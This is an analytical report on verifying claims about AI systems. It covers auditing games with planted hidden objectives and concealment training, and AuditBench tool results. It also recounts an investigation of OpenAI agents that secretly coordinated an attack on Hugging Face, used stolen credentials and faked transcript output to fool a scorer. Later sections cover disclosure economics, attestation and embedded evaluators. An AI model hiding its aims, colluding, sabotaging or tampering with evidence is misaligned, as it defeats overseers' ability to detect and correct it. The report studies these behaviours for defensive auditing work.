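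Requiring auditability by law would work even if it brought companies no higher price or lower premium, because no company in the market could save money by omitting it. Foreign competitors could still undercut those companies in markets where the law did not apply. The loss of capability would also depend on what the law required. Requiring courts to use readable models for decisions based on tabular data might reduce accuracy very little. With present methods, requiring every frontier model to have readable weights would probably keep frontier models off the market.

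## What audits of AI systems can and cannot establish

Choosing an auditable design makes sense only if audits find the faults that people care about. Researchers test this with auditing games, in which one team plants a fault in a model and auditors who do not know what it is try to find it. The first team knows the answer, so it can tell whether the auditors were right, which is seldom possible in an audit of a real model.

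### The auditing game of March 2025

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game. They planted a hidden objective involving reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. A biased reward model scores some answers higher than they deserve. The team trained a language model on artificial documents describing about fifty such biases, including a preference for answers that recommend films and one for writing "31.0 days" instead of "31 days". They then trained the model to exploit these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

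*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated a model discovered the objective Anthropic had trained it to hide. This is a good result for a hidden fault, but four teams and one model are too few to show how often such an audit would succeed.

An audit's success depends heavily on what the auditors can see. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that when Anthropic later gave the same problem to AI agents, tools for looking inside the model and for searching its training data were key to solving it. Ordinary customers have neither kind of tool. In another game from 2025, query access alone was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability.

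Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model that anyone can study. The last stage of training taught the model to withstand questioning, and afterwards it almost never admitted its objective, even to a questioner who already knew what it was. The researchers also had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. This method had revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of attempts on Marks's model, but it failed on the new model.

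Looking inside the copy was more promising. A tool isolated one feature, a pattern of activity in the model, that became active where the model exploited a bias. Before this training, however, the same feature had responded mainly to technical text such as chemistry terms. The researchers were unsure whether finding the feature would have led an auditor to the hidden objective.

### Automated auditors

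People can play a particular game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can start afresh each time, so researchers can measure how often it succeeds. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that its agent solved Marks's game in 13% of runs. The agent tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

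Pooling runs mainly protects against bad luck in a single run. If runs were independent and each had a 13% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed about 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), but someone would still have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse on unfamiliar faults.

AuditBench covers a wider range of faults. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and made four versions of each, 56 models in all. Some of the behaviours appear in most conversations, such as flattering every user. Others appear rarely, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. They then trained each model not to confess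 its behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger form of training. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, among models trained on documents, confessions fell from about 51% of test prompts to about 2% after the stronger form.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the audited model, and in most configurations it had one other tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and ended each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

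| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Messages that the model wrote as if it were the user, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Answers whose first words the auditor supplied, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
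| Changes to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The helper was a second AI model that wrote a wide variety of prompts for the tool. Without this helper, the agent often neglected its tools. For example, it never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Some tools did harm by distracting the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the model roughly a third as often as it did without them, and in half of these runs it used its questions to pursue behaviors Petri had flagged, such as self-preservation.

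How a model acquired its fault mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned their faults from documents and received the milder concealment training. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned their faults from examples and received the stronger training. On those models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of these groups a model with a real hidden aim would resemble.

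Tools for looking inside the models raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but made results slightly worse on models with the stronger concealment training. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding about Marks's game, but the agents, tools and planted faults were all different. Even useful internal evidence did not always lead to the answer. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that just reproduced the expected test results. A tool showed the agent features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

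These rates describe a weak auditor with a small budget, so a stronger one might do better. But they also overstate the auditor's reliability, because every model in AuditBench has a planted fault and the agent may make nine wrong guesses without penalty. The benchmark therefore does not measure how often an auditor would report a fault in a sound model. A regulator would need to know that rate as well as how often the auditor misses real faults.

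In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, but did not train them to hide the sabotage. They gave these and two harmless versions to Samuel Bowman, who normally helps to audit Anthropic's models before release. An automated agent first tested the models in about 2,100 conversations. Bowman then identified all five correctly within two hours.

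The agent's report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always recorded the sabotage, but this evidence was lost in the overall summary and average scores. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. The result is encouraging for faults that a model does not conceal, but the sample is very small. An auditor who missed 63% of such saboteurs would still catch all three about one time in twenty.

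### Whether people gain from inspection

Bowman read conversations, in which sabotage is fairly easy to recognise, but experiments in which people read a model's workings have been less encouraging. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model, a weighted sum of features such as floor area. The model had either two features or eight, and participants saw either its weights and predicted price or only the price. The predicted prices were the same for everyone, so any difference in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

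Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model as a black box, even though doing so would have improved their estimates. The last two apartments in the test had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the weights were less likely to correct this mistake.

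The likely reason is that the weights took up attention that people needed for the apartment itself. When the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual layout, the difference between the groups almost vanished. In another experiment, participants wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than participants in earlier experiments had. An auditor could adopt both measures with little effort, by having software mark unusual cases and by writing down what a reliable system should do before inspecting the model.

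These participants were members of the public whom the researchers recruited online and paid $2.50 each, and they were using a model rather than looking for faults in it. Trained auditors would probably do better, but their task would also be much harder than reading eight weights. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out a model's answer by hand, or to say how it would change if the input changed slightly. Accuracy fell as the number of operations rose.

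Training can also make a language model's answers more persuasive without making them more correct. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on difficult questions and programming tasks in which training on human approval made wrong answers more convincing to the people judging them. So people who feel they understand a system may not have become better at finding its errors.

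### The limits of attention in the Hugging Face investigation

Auditors of a large incident may be unable to read most of the evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the findings of three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices after the attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They left more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of word fragments long.

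If each transcript had only one million fragments, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and more than 30 working years to read the whole set.

The investigators therefore had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and pick out passages for people to examine. These agents often managed further agents of their own, and the work used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself too much for three people to check. METR is frank about what went wrong:

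- One agent left out a large amount of data when it made a draft chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The investigators did not notice some of these errors for some time.
- The reading agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.
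- About 5% of the agents in the attack were running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that analysed it. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have.

METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but says people could not have done a similar investigation in six days without AI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

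The agents had also tampered with the evidence, a problem that more time would not have solved. They expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts, and some developed ways to show one command in the record while running another. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". METR found clear signs of such faking in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases it found were small and obvious, but its software had missed at least one of them, and a more skilful fake might have left no detectable signs.

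The investigation still produced fairly strong evidence of who did what and when. To check whether they had the right transcripts, the researchers took 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This check depended on having two separate records, the message board and the transcripts. It also depended on the cooperation of OpenAI, which first supplied only about 285 transcripts and provided the larger set for the third visit. The report's account of the agents' reasons is weaker because it relies more on summaries that nobody could fully check.

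### Why the absence of a fault is harder to establish

The Hugging Face investigators at least knew that an attack had taken place, but an auditor who has to confirm that a model has no hidden aim does not know what to look for or whether there is anything to find.

One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. The auditing agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. But when the agent had the model write users' messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, because it had been trained on conversations with such people. The agent could then ask for feedback as an Anthropic researcher, ask again as someone else, and compare the replies. With this tool and a helper, it found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with milder concealment training. An auditor who suspects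 the right fault can confirm it with a simple experiment, but such experiments cannot confirm that a model has no faults, because the auditor would have to think of every possible fault and every situation that might trigger it.

The task is easier if the relying party names the behaviour in advance. Anthropic built another agent that writes tests for a behaviour researchers specify, and its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. The tests failed mostly on subtle or rare behaviours, and a hidden aim might well be both.

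Suppose that 10 of every 100 models had a hidden aim, and that an audit never flagged a model without one. If the audit caught 58% of the models with hidden aims, the best rate in AuditBench, it would pass about 94 models, including about four with a hidden aim. A clean result would then lower the chance of a hidden aim from 10% to about 4.5%. At the 22% rate for the hardest group, the audit would pass about 98 models, including about eight with a hidden aim, and a clean result would lower the chance only to about 8%. To lower it to 1%, the audit would have to catch about 91% of the models with hidden aims. Repeating the audit helps only if it misses different hidden aims each time, and an auditing agent that never creates the situation that triggers a hidden aim will miss it every time.

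Even these figures apply to natural faults only if planted faults are as hard to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the narrow extra training they used changes a small and readable part of a model, so a fault that developed gradually during ordinary training might be harder to find. Some models can recognise a test and may behave well only during it. Computer scientists have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a developer can give some models faults that no efficient examination will find.

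### Whether deployment requires understanding

Konrad and colleagues think that, in any case, a regulator deciding whether a hospital or bank may use an AI system should not insist on an explanation of its internal workings. Patients don't need a theory of how surgeons think before letting them operate. They rely on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring of results, liability, and the power to withdraw a licence, and Konrad and colleagues want similar arrangements for AI. They accept that evidence about a model's internals is useful, but deny that it should be decisive.

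Konrad and colleagues propose that regulators authorise particular uses of a model rather than the model in general, because AI can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. In one experiment they cite, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on a task beyond its ability, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. The proposal sets six conditions for each use: a defined scope, outputs that someone independent can check, monitoring after release, a named party who is responsible, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing permission. A system that lacks any one of these fails, however well it does on the others.

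This is a sensible way to regulate a system that reads X-rays or scores loan applications. Its mistakes affect one case at a time, people can often discover them, and a regulator can stop the system before the total harm becomes very large. The proposal would require more than regulators usually get. A review that the paper cites found that only 9% of the documents for AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration included a forward-looking study of performance after release.

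The comparison with surgeons is much less convincing if the worry is a hidden aim. Monitoring a surgeon is informative because her past results are a fair guide to her future ones. A model with a hidden aim might produce excellent results until it could do something irreversible, and withdrawing its licence afterwards would be no use. Konrad and colleagues acknowledge that models which recognise tests can undermine monitoring, and recommend several independent evaluators. That would help if the evaluators had different blind spots, but they might all see the same good behaviour.

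The scope of a general-purpose model is also hard to define. Treutlein and colleagues describe how Anthropic uses existing Claude models to write research code, monitor other agents and assess new models, and a licence for use in a hospital would not cover any of this. The regulator in the opening case could reasonably allow the company's model to answer customers' questions under Konrad's six conditions. But it still could not say with confidence whether the model has a hidden aim, and the rival company would have learned nothing about the computing limit.

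### How well auditors can test different claims now

With present methods, the claims discussed so far rank roughly as follows, from the easiest to establish to the hardest.

1. Very well: a statement that a program can check completely, such as that a proof in Lean is valid.
2. Well, if the records are complete and the system could not alter them: what a system or a company did. Examples are which emails an agent sent and how much computing power went into a model.
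3. Well, if the model behaves in tests as it does in use: how often it makes a specified error on a specified kind of input.
4. Well, once someone has found it: that a model has a particular fault. An example that others can repeat is strong evidence, even if the auditor came across it by luck.
5. Fairly well for common behaviours and poorly for rare ones: that a model lacks a behaviour named in advance. Open sabotage belongs here, on the evidence of one small game in which a person had to read the conversations.
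6. In part: why a system acted as it did, judging from its written reasoning and internal features.
7. Poorly: that a model has no concealed fault of a kind nobody has named. The best automated results find little more than half of planted faults, and far fewer when the concealment training is strong.
8. Hardly at all: that a highly capable model has no hidden aim, if it may recognise the audit and adjust its behaviour.

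## How an audit changes the cost of believing a claim

An audit that is sometimes wrong can still be useful if its result is reliable enough to change what someone does. To judge how useful a pass is to the regulator or the rival company in the opening case, it helps to know what happens when nobody can check a claim. Economists worked this out decades ago, using the example of second-hand cars.

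### How doubt can stop a trade

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the best-known account. In its model, only a car's owner knows how good it is. The cars' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold.

Suppose the going price is 1. Owners who value their cars at more than 1 keep them, so the cars on offer are worth 0.5 to their owners on average. Buyers value the average car at 0.75, so they won't pay 1. If the price drops to 0.8, more owners withdraw, and the average falls to 0.4, which is worth only 0.6 to a buyer. At any price p, the average car on offer is worth 0.75p to buyers, so nobody trades. Akerlof concludes that the cost of dishonesty includes both the money cheated buyers lose and the honest business that dishonesty drives out.

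AI developers could face the same problem. Customers who can't tell a carefully tested model from a carelessly tested one will pay the same for both, so a developer that spends more on testing can't recover the money. But the comparison fits claims about computing power better than claims about a model's hidden aims, which the developer may be unable to check itself. In Akerlof's model, if owners knew no more than buyers, all the cars could still sell at a price between 1 and 1.5. Shared ignorance stops a deal only if the odds are bad enough that the buyer expects to lose.

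### When sellers disclose without being asked

Car owners in Akerlof's model cannot prove anything about their cars. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers sellers who can prove what they say and cannot lie, but may stay silent. He imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If the label says "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they should assume that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number, even when it is low.

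Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can hide facts but not misstate them. The result holds if communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. If these conditions held for AI developers and their customers, nobody would need to force developers to publish their test results, because customers would assume the worst about any that were withheld.

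The cost of proving a safety score can lead developers to leave it unproven. Suppose that models have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, that customers pay a price equal to the score they expect, and that proving a score costs the developer 40. A developer that proves a score of 90 receives 90 and keeps 50. A developer that proves a score of 80 keeps 40. It would receive the same amount without proof if every developer below 80 also offered none, because the unproven scores would average 40. Only developers with scores above 80 therefore prove them, and customers cannot distinguish a model that scores 75 from one that scores 5.

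A less precise certificate can lead more developers to get certified. If it shows only that a model scored above 50, certified models average 75, and their developers keep 35 after paying for the certificate. Silent developers receive 25, so everyone above 50 now pays for it. *Coarse Grades* argues more generally that when certification is costly, a certifier who wants to inform the public as well as possible should always withhold some detail, because the extra participation is worth more than the lost precision. For AI, a pass-or-fail result also exposes less of what the developer wants to keep secret.

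A limit on what customers can absorb also weakens disclosure. If a customer has time for only ten of a developer's 1,000 test results, the developer can show the ten best. In Milgrom's version of this problem, a rational buyer assumes that the hidden results are no better than the worst one shown. The buyer isn't fooled, but learns little about the other 990. Milgrom also points out that his main result depends on a demanding condition, which is that the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". That statement is one of the hardest to check when an AI developer makes it. And if a developer has never tested for some fault, its silence doesn't indicate that the fault exists.

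When a claim is too costly to explain or check, Grossman suggests a warranty against something easier to observe. Few buyers can judge how well a car is built, but they can all see when it breaks down. A developer could similarly promise to pay for damage its model causes, though only up to what it can afford.

In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) reviewed studies of healthcare, education and finance and found that sellers often do not disclose everything voluntarily, which creates a need for third parties. One early example is an American fire insurers' bureau that, from 1894, tested electrical devices for a fee so that makers of safe devices could distinguish themselves from inferior competitors.

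### What an audit is worth

Suppose that approving the model in the opening case is worth 100 to the regulator if the developer's claim is true and costs it 200 if the claim is false. The regulator thinks the claim is 60% likely to be true. Approving without an audit has an expected value of

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20

so the regulator declines, which is worth 0. To approve, it would have to think the claim more than two-thirds likely to be true. If the claim is in fact true, the public loses a useful model because the developer cannot prove it.

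Now suppose an audit catches 90% of false claims and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones, and the regulator approves the model only after a pass. A true claim that passes has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and a false one that passes has a probability of 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. The expected value is 54 − 8 = 46, so the regulator should be willing to pay up to 46 for the audit. In general, the value is

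p(1 − a)G − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c

where p is the chance that the claim is true, G the gain if it is, L the loss if it is false, d the share of false claims the audit catches, a the share of true claims it wrongly rejects, and c its cost.

| False claims caught | Chance that a claim is true after a pass | Value of approving after a pass, before the audit's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 46 |
| 58% | 76% | 20.4 |
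| 50% | 73% | 14 |
| 22% | 63% | −8.4 |

The 58% is the best detection rate in the AuditBench experiments, and the 22% is the rate for the hardest group of models. AuditBench did not measure false alarms, so the table assumes a 10% false-alarm rate throughout. At 22% detection, the regulator would lose by approving even after a pass, so it would decline whatever the result, and the audit would be worthless even if it were free. In this example, an audit has to catch about a third of false claims to have any value.

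Auditable design can change three quantities in the formula. Here, each extra percentage point of detection adds 0.8 to the value, each percentage point fewer false alarms adds 0.6, and any saving in the cost of the audit adds the amount saved. The formula also shows when a more readable model is the better choice despite being less capable. If the readable model is 10% less useful, so that G falls from 100 to 90, but the audit catches 90% of false claims instead of 50%, the value rises from 14 to 40.6.

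A loss of 200 is far too small to represent the worst things a hidden aim could do. If the loss is 2,000, approving after a pass from the 90% audit has a value of −26, and the audit has to catch more than 93% of false claims to be useful. If the loss is 20,000, it has to catch more than 99.3%. Relying parties therefore need the most reliable audits for the claims that auditors find hardest to test.

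An audit can also harm the developer. Suppose the developer knows its claim is true and would gain 50 from approval. It has a 90% chance of passing, so the audit is worth 45 to it, minus whatever it loses by exposing its secrets. If that loss is 60, it will refuse the audit, even though the regulator would value the audit at 46. Unlike a rival company, a regulator may be able to compel the developer to accept the audit.

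### Checking some reports and trusting others

The parties can save money by auditing only some reports. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, analyses a firm whose earnings an outside investor can learn only through a costly audit. If nobody audits, the investor's payment cannot depend on earnings, because the firm would always report whatever let it pay least. In the best contract of this kind, the firm pays a fixed sum without an audit in good years, and the investor audits only when the firm says it cannot pay. This is roughly how a bond works, with bankruptcy proceedings as the audit.

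Townsend also shows that auditing low reports at random can do better than auditing all of them. Suppose the firm owes 50 if it earned 100 and 20 if it earned 40. A firm that earned 100 but reports 40 keeps 80 instead of 50 if it isn't audited. If it loses everything when caught, auditing 37.5% of low reports is enough to remove the average gain from lying, because a lying firm then keeps 0.625 × 80 = 50 on average.

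The same reasoning suggests auditing AI developers mainly when they make a claim that would exempt them from a duty, such as that a model is too small to fall under an agreed limit. Whether the threat of an audit also keeps rivals to an agreement depends on their strategic choices. But Townsend assumes that an audit reveals the truth without error, which no audit for hidden aims can do. In his scheme, the firm's own report also triggers the audit, and a developer that does not know its model has a hidden aim will never make a report that triggers one.

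### A trusted third party

The most familiar way to keep secrets from the relying party is to show them only to an outside auditor. The two sides first agree on the claim and how to test it, and the auditor then reports only whether the claim passed.

The main advantage of a human audit over the technical methods is that it works for any claim a person can investigate, including vague and unexpected ones. But the relying party gets testimony rather than proof, so it has to trust that the auditor is honest and competent, that the developer handed over genuine and complete material, and that no secrets leak. A human audit can also be expensive, as METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was.

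Avin and colleagues suggest that secure multiparty computation could limit what auditors see. It lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Two companies could use it to learn whether both had kept to a computing limit, without either revealing how much computing it had used. But the calculation would not stop a company from entering a false number.

### Attestation by secure hardware

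Attestation replaces part of the auditor's testimony with a statement signed by a chip. In a simple version it works as follows:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip and publishes a matching key that anyone can use to check its signatures.
2. When a program starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered the program. The fingerprint can cover the model's weights as well.
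3. The relying party sends a new random number. The chip signs the number together with the fingerprint, so the developer cannot reuse an old statement.
4. The relying party checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the version an auditor examined.

The relying party then has good evidence that this version ran on this chip, without having seen the code or the weights. Ordinary audits don't provide this evidence, so a developer could show the auditor one model and give customers another.

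Attestation can prove that a program ran, but not that the program is safe. A chip will sign the fingerprint of a model with a hidden aim as it would any other model's. Attestation also doesn't show what happened on other chips. If a company attests that one training run stayed within the agreed limit, its rival can't rule out a second run in another building without a complete inventory of the company's chips.

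The relying party must trust the manufacturer, the chip's design and the secrecy of the key. The key's secrecy is a particular worry because whoever physically holds a machine has the best opportunity to attack it, and the machine usually belongs to the developer whose claim is in question. Two states might also disagree about which country's manufacturer to trust.

Attestation should need far less computing power than a mathematical proof. The chip runs the model once, as usual, and adds encryption and signatures, though the delay depends on how much data moves in and out of protected memory. Installing suitable chips may be the larger expense. Brundage and colleagues recommended in 2020 that industry and academia develop security features for AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run large models, or agree on how to use the secure areas of ordinary processors.

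### Zero-knowledge proofs about a model

A zero-knowledge proof lets people check a claim about a model without trusting a chip or a person who has seen the model. Random tests can check a huge calculation without repeating it. Suppose someone claims to have multiplied two tables of numbers, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the work by the standard method takes a billion multiplications. A checker can pick a random list of 1,000 numbers, multiply it by the second table and then the first, and compare the result with the same list multiplied by the claimed answer. This takes about three million multiplications, and a wrong answer is very unlikely to pass. Zero-knowledge systems use more elaborate tests of this kind and also disguise the numbers.

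Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, applies the method to language models one layer at a time:

1. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, like the one Kroll and colleagues proposed for the tax office's rule.
2. Software turns each layer's arithmetic into equations. Some functions are awkward to express this way, so it replaces them with lookup tables, which barely changed the models' predictions in Wang's measurements.
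3. The developer's computer produces a proof that each layer's output follows from its input and the committed weights. A chain of fingerprints shows that every layer began with the numbers the previous one produced.
4. An auditor or customer checks the proofs without learning the weights or the activations.

For a 12-layer model, the proofs total about 83 kilobytes. An auditor with little time can choose to check only some of the layers, but the full guarantee requires checking all of them. The method doesn't hide the customer's question from the company that runs the model.

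According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a valid proof certifies that a precisely specified relation holds, given the proof system's security assumptions. If the relation covers the model, the input and the computation, the proof shows that the provider did what the customer asked. *VeriLoRA* (2025) distinguishes proofs that a model produced an answer, that a developer trained it in a stated way, and that it achieved certain results, such as a level of accuracy or fairness on a set of tests. The last kind comes closest to what a regulator wants. But a proof that a model behaved well on 10,000 test questions is only as informative as the questions, and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would still pass with a valid proof. Someone must also check that the equations express the claim people care about.

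Cryptographic proofs of inference are much faster to check than to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a system called zkLLM on Llama-2-7B, a fairly small model from 2023. Producing the proof took 388 seconds and checking it took 2.4 seconds. *DiFR* (2025) cites another system that needed about 2,646 seconds for each word fragment from the same model. The same paper gives a proving time of about 18 days, plus 23 days for commitments, for a 2,000-fragment answer that a 13-billion-parameter model could write in about a minute.

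Researchers are trying to reduce the work of producing and checking these proofs. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a version of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, whose proof size and checking time stay constant. That helps the customer more than the developer, who still has to produce the proof. Faster chips will help too, though *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* warns that speeding up one step doesn't guarantee a faster system. If a step takes half the proving time, making it ten times faster reduces the total by only 45%.

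Developers can also accept a weaker guarantee and give up some secrecy in exchange for speed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a protocol in which the provider commits to every intermediate number in the calculation, then reveals the numbers along a path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes about 12, but the proof contains some of the model's weights and activations.

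Random audits like Townsend's could also reduce the amount of proving. A developer could commit to all its outputs and prove only those that an auditor then picks at random. If 1% of runs secretly used a different model, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. At zkLLM's speed, 300 proofs would take about 32 hours, which is far too slow for a chatbot's customers but reasonable for a yearly audit of a small model. Proving would have to become much faster before such an audit was practical for the largest models.

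### Who vouches for the auditor

With each of these methods, the relying party must trust someone else: the auditor in a third-party audit, the chip maker in attestation, or the people who checked the mathematics and the software in a zero-knowledge proof. Akerlof notes that an institution that certifies others must be credible, and that unreliable schools reduce the prospects of their able students.

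Markets do not reliably produce credible certifiers. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, find that a profit-maximising certifier designs its service so that only some sellers learn their own quality, and the market gets partial information. Concern for reputation does not fully solve the problem, and in a model by Bouvard and Levy (2018) it can lead a certifier to provide worse information. Competition from a second certifier helps if each seller can use only one, but makes the problem worse if sellers can collect several certificates. Dranove and Jin give the example of bond-rating agencies, which many people blamed for rating firms as financially sound before the 2008 financial crisis. The value of AI auditors' verdicts therefore depends partly on how independent the auditors are and who pays them.

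It might seem that the auditor needs an auditor, who needs another, without end. The regulator's example suggests that the chain can be short. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the auditor would pass any claim at all. Approving after a pass is then worth

0.8 × 46 + 0.2 × (−20) = 32.8

which is less than 46 but much better than declining. The regulator should ignore the audit only if it thinks the chance of a worthless auditor is above about 70%. If it could find out for certain whether the auditor was honest, it would approve nothing on the word of a dishonest one, and the value would rise to 0.8 × 46 = 36.8. Investigating the auditor is therefore worth at most 4, and investigating the investigator would usually be worth less still.

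The regulator can stop there because it needs only enough confidence to act. It can tolerate much less doubt about the auditor if the audit is weaker or the possible loss is larger. If the audit catches only half of false claims, a 41% chance that the auditor is worthless is enough to make the audit useless.

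## Outside auditors inside AI companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices, with access to unreleased models and internal records. On 12 September Amodei had promised to embed evaluators in Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. The agreements that followed test the third premise, that developers and auditors can make a company's claims believable to people who never see the evidence.

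The two sides argued first about who would control the reports. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, although both had publicly endorsed editorial independence in September. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over whole reports. The companies reasonably fear that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival. This creates a problem for any audit, because the same information, such as a training method that speeds up research, can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk.

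### A scale for assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the paper that defines such audits as rigorous third-party verification, also proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence a reader can place in an auditor's conclusion. It was published in January 2026 by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, first author of the 2020 report on verifiable claims. Level 1 is time-limited testing by a third party with limited access, much like the outside evaluations that AI companies already used. The higher levels require deeper access and rely less on the company's word. At level 4, auditors verify claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. AVERI calls this level treaty-grade because states could base an international agreement on it. It recommends level 1 as a baseline for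 frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

The scale grades the evidence, not the system's safety, so auditors could reach level 4 and conclude that a model is dangerous. The level they can reach also depends on the claim they are checking. With a complete inventory of chips and reliable records, auditors might one day give treaty-grade assurance that a developer is complying with a limit on computing power. They could not now give the same assurance that a model has no hidden aim, whatever their access, because the available tests miss too many of the hidden aims that researchers deliberately plant in models.

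### What the evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers:

1. Evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report on these terms.
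2. Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge in public.
3. Evaluators have similar publication rights and access like an employee's. METR is in this tier.

Six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic generally tries to share architecture after an internal review if the stakes justify it. METR has to keep this team's work confidential, even from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

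OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Two of them, Apollo Research and Transluce, have published enough of their terms to compare them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Most internal systems that Anthropic's risk teams use | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models with their raw chains of thought, selected internal tests, transcripts and safety documents |
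| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can object publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions | Non-public information; Transluce can say whether this affected its conclusions |
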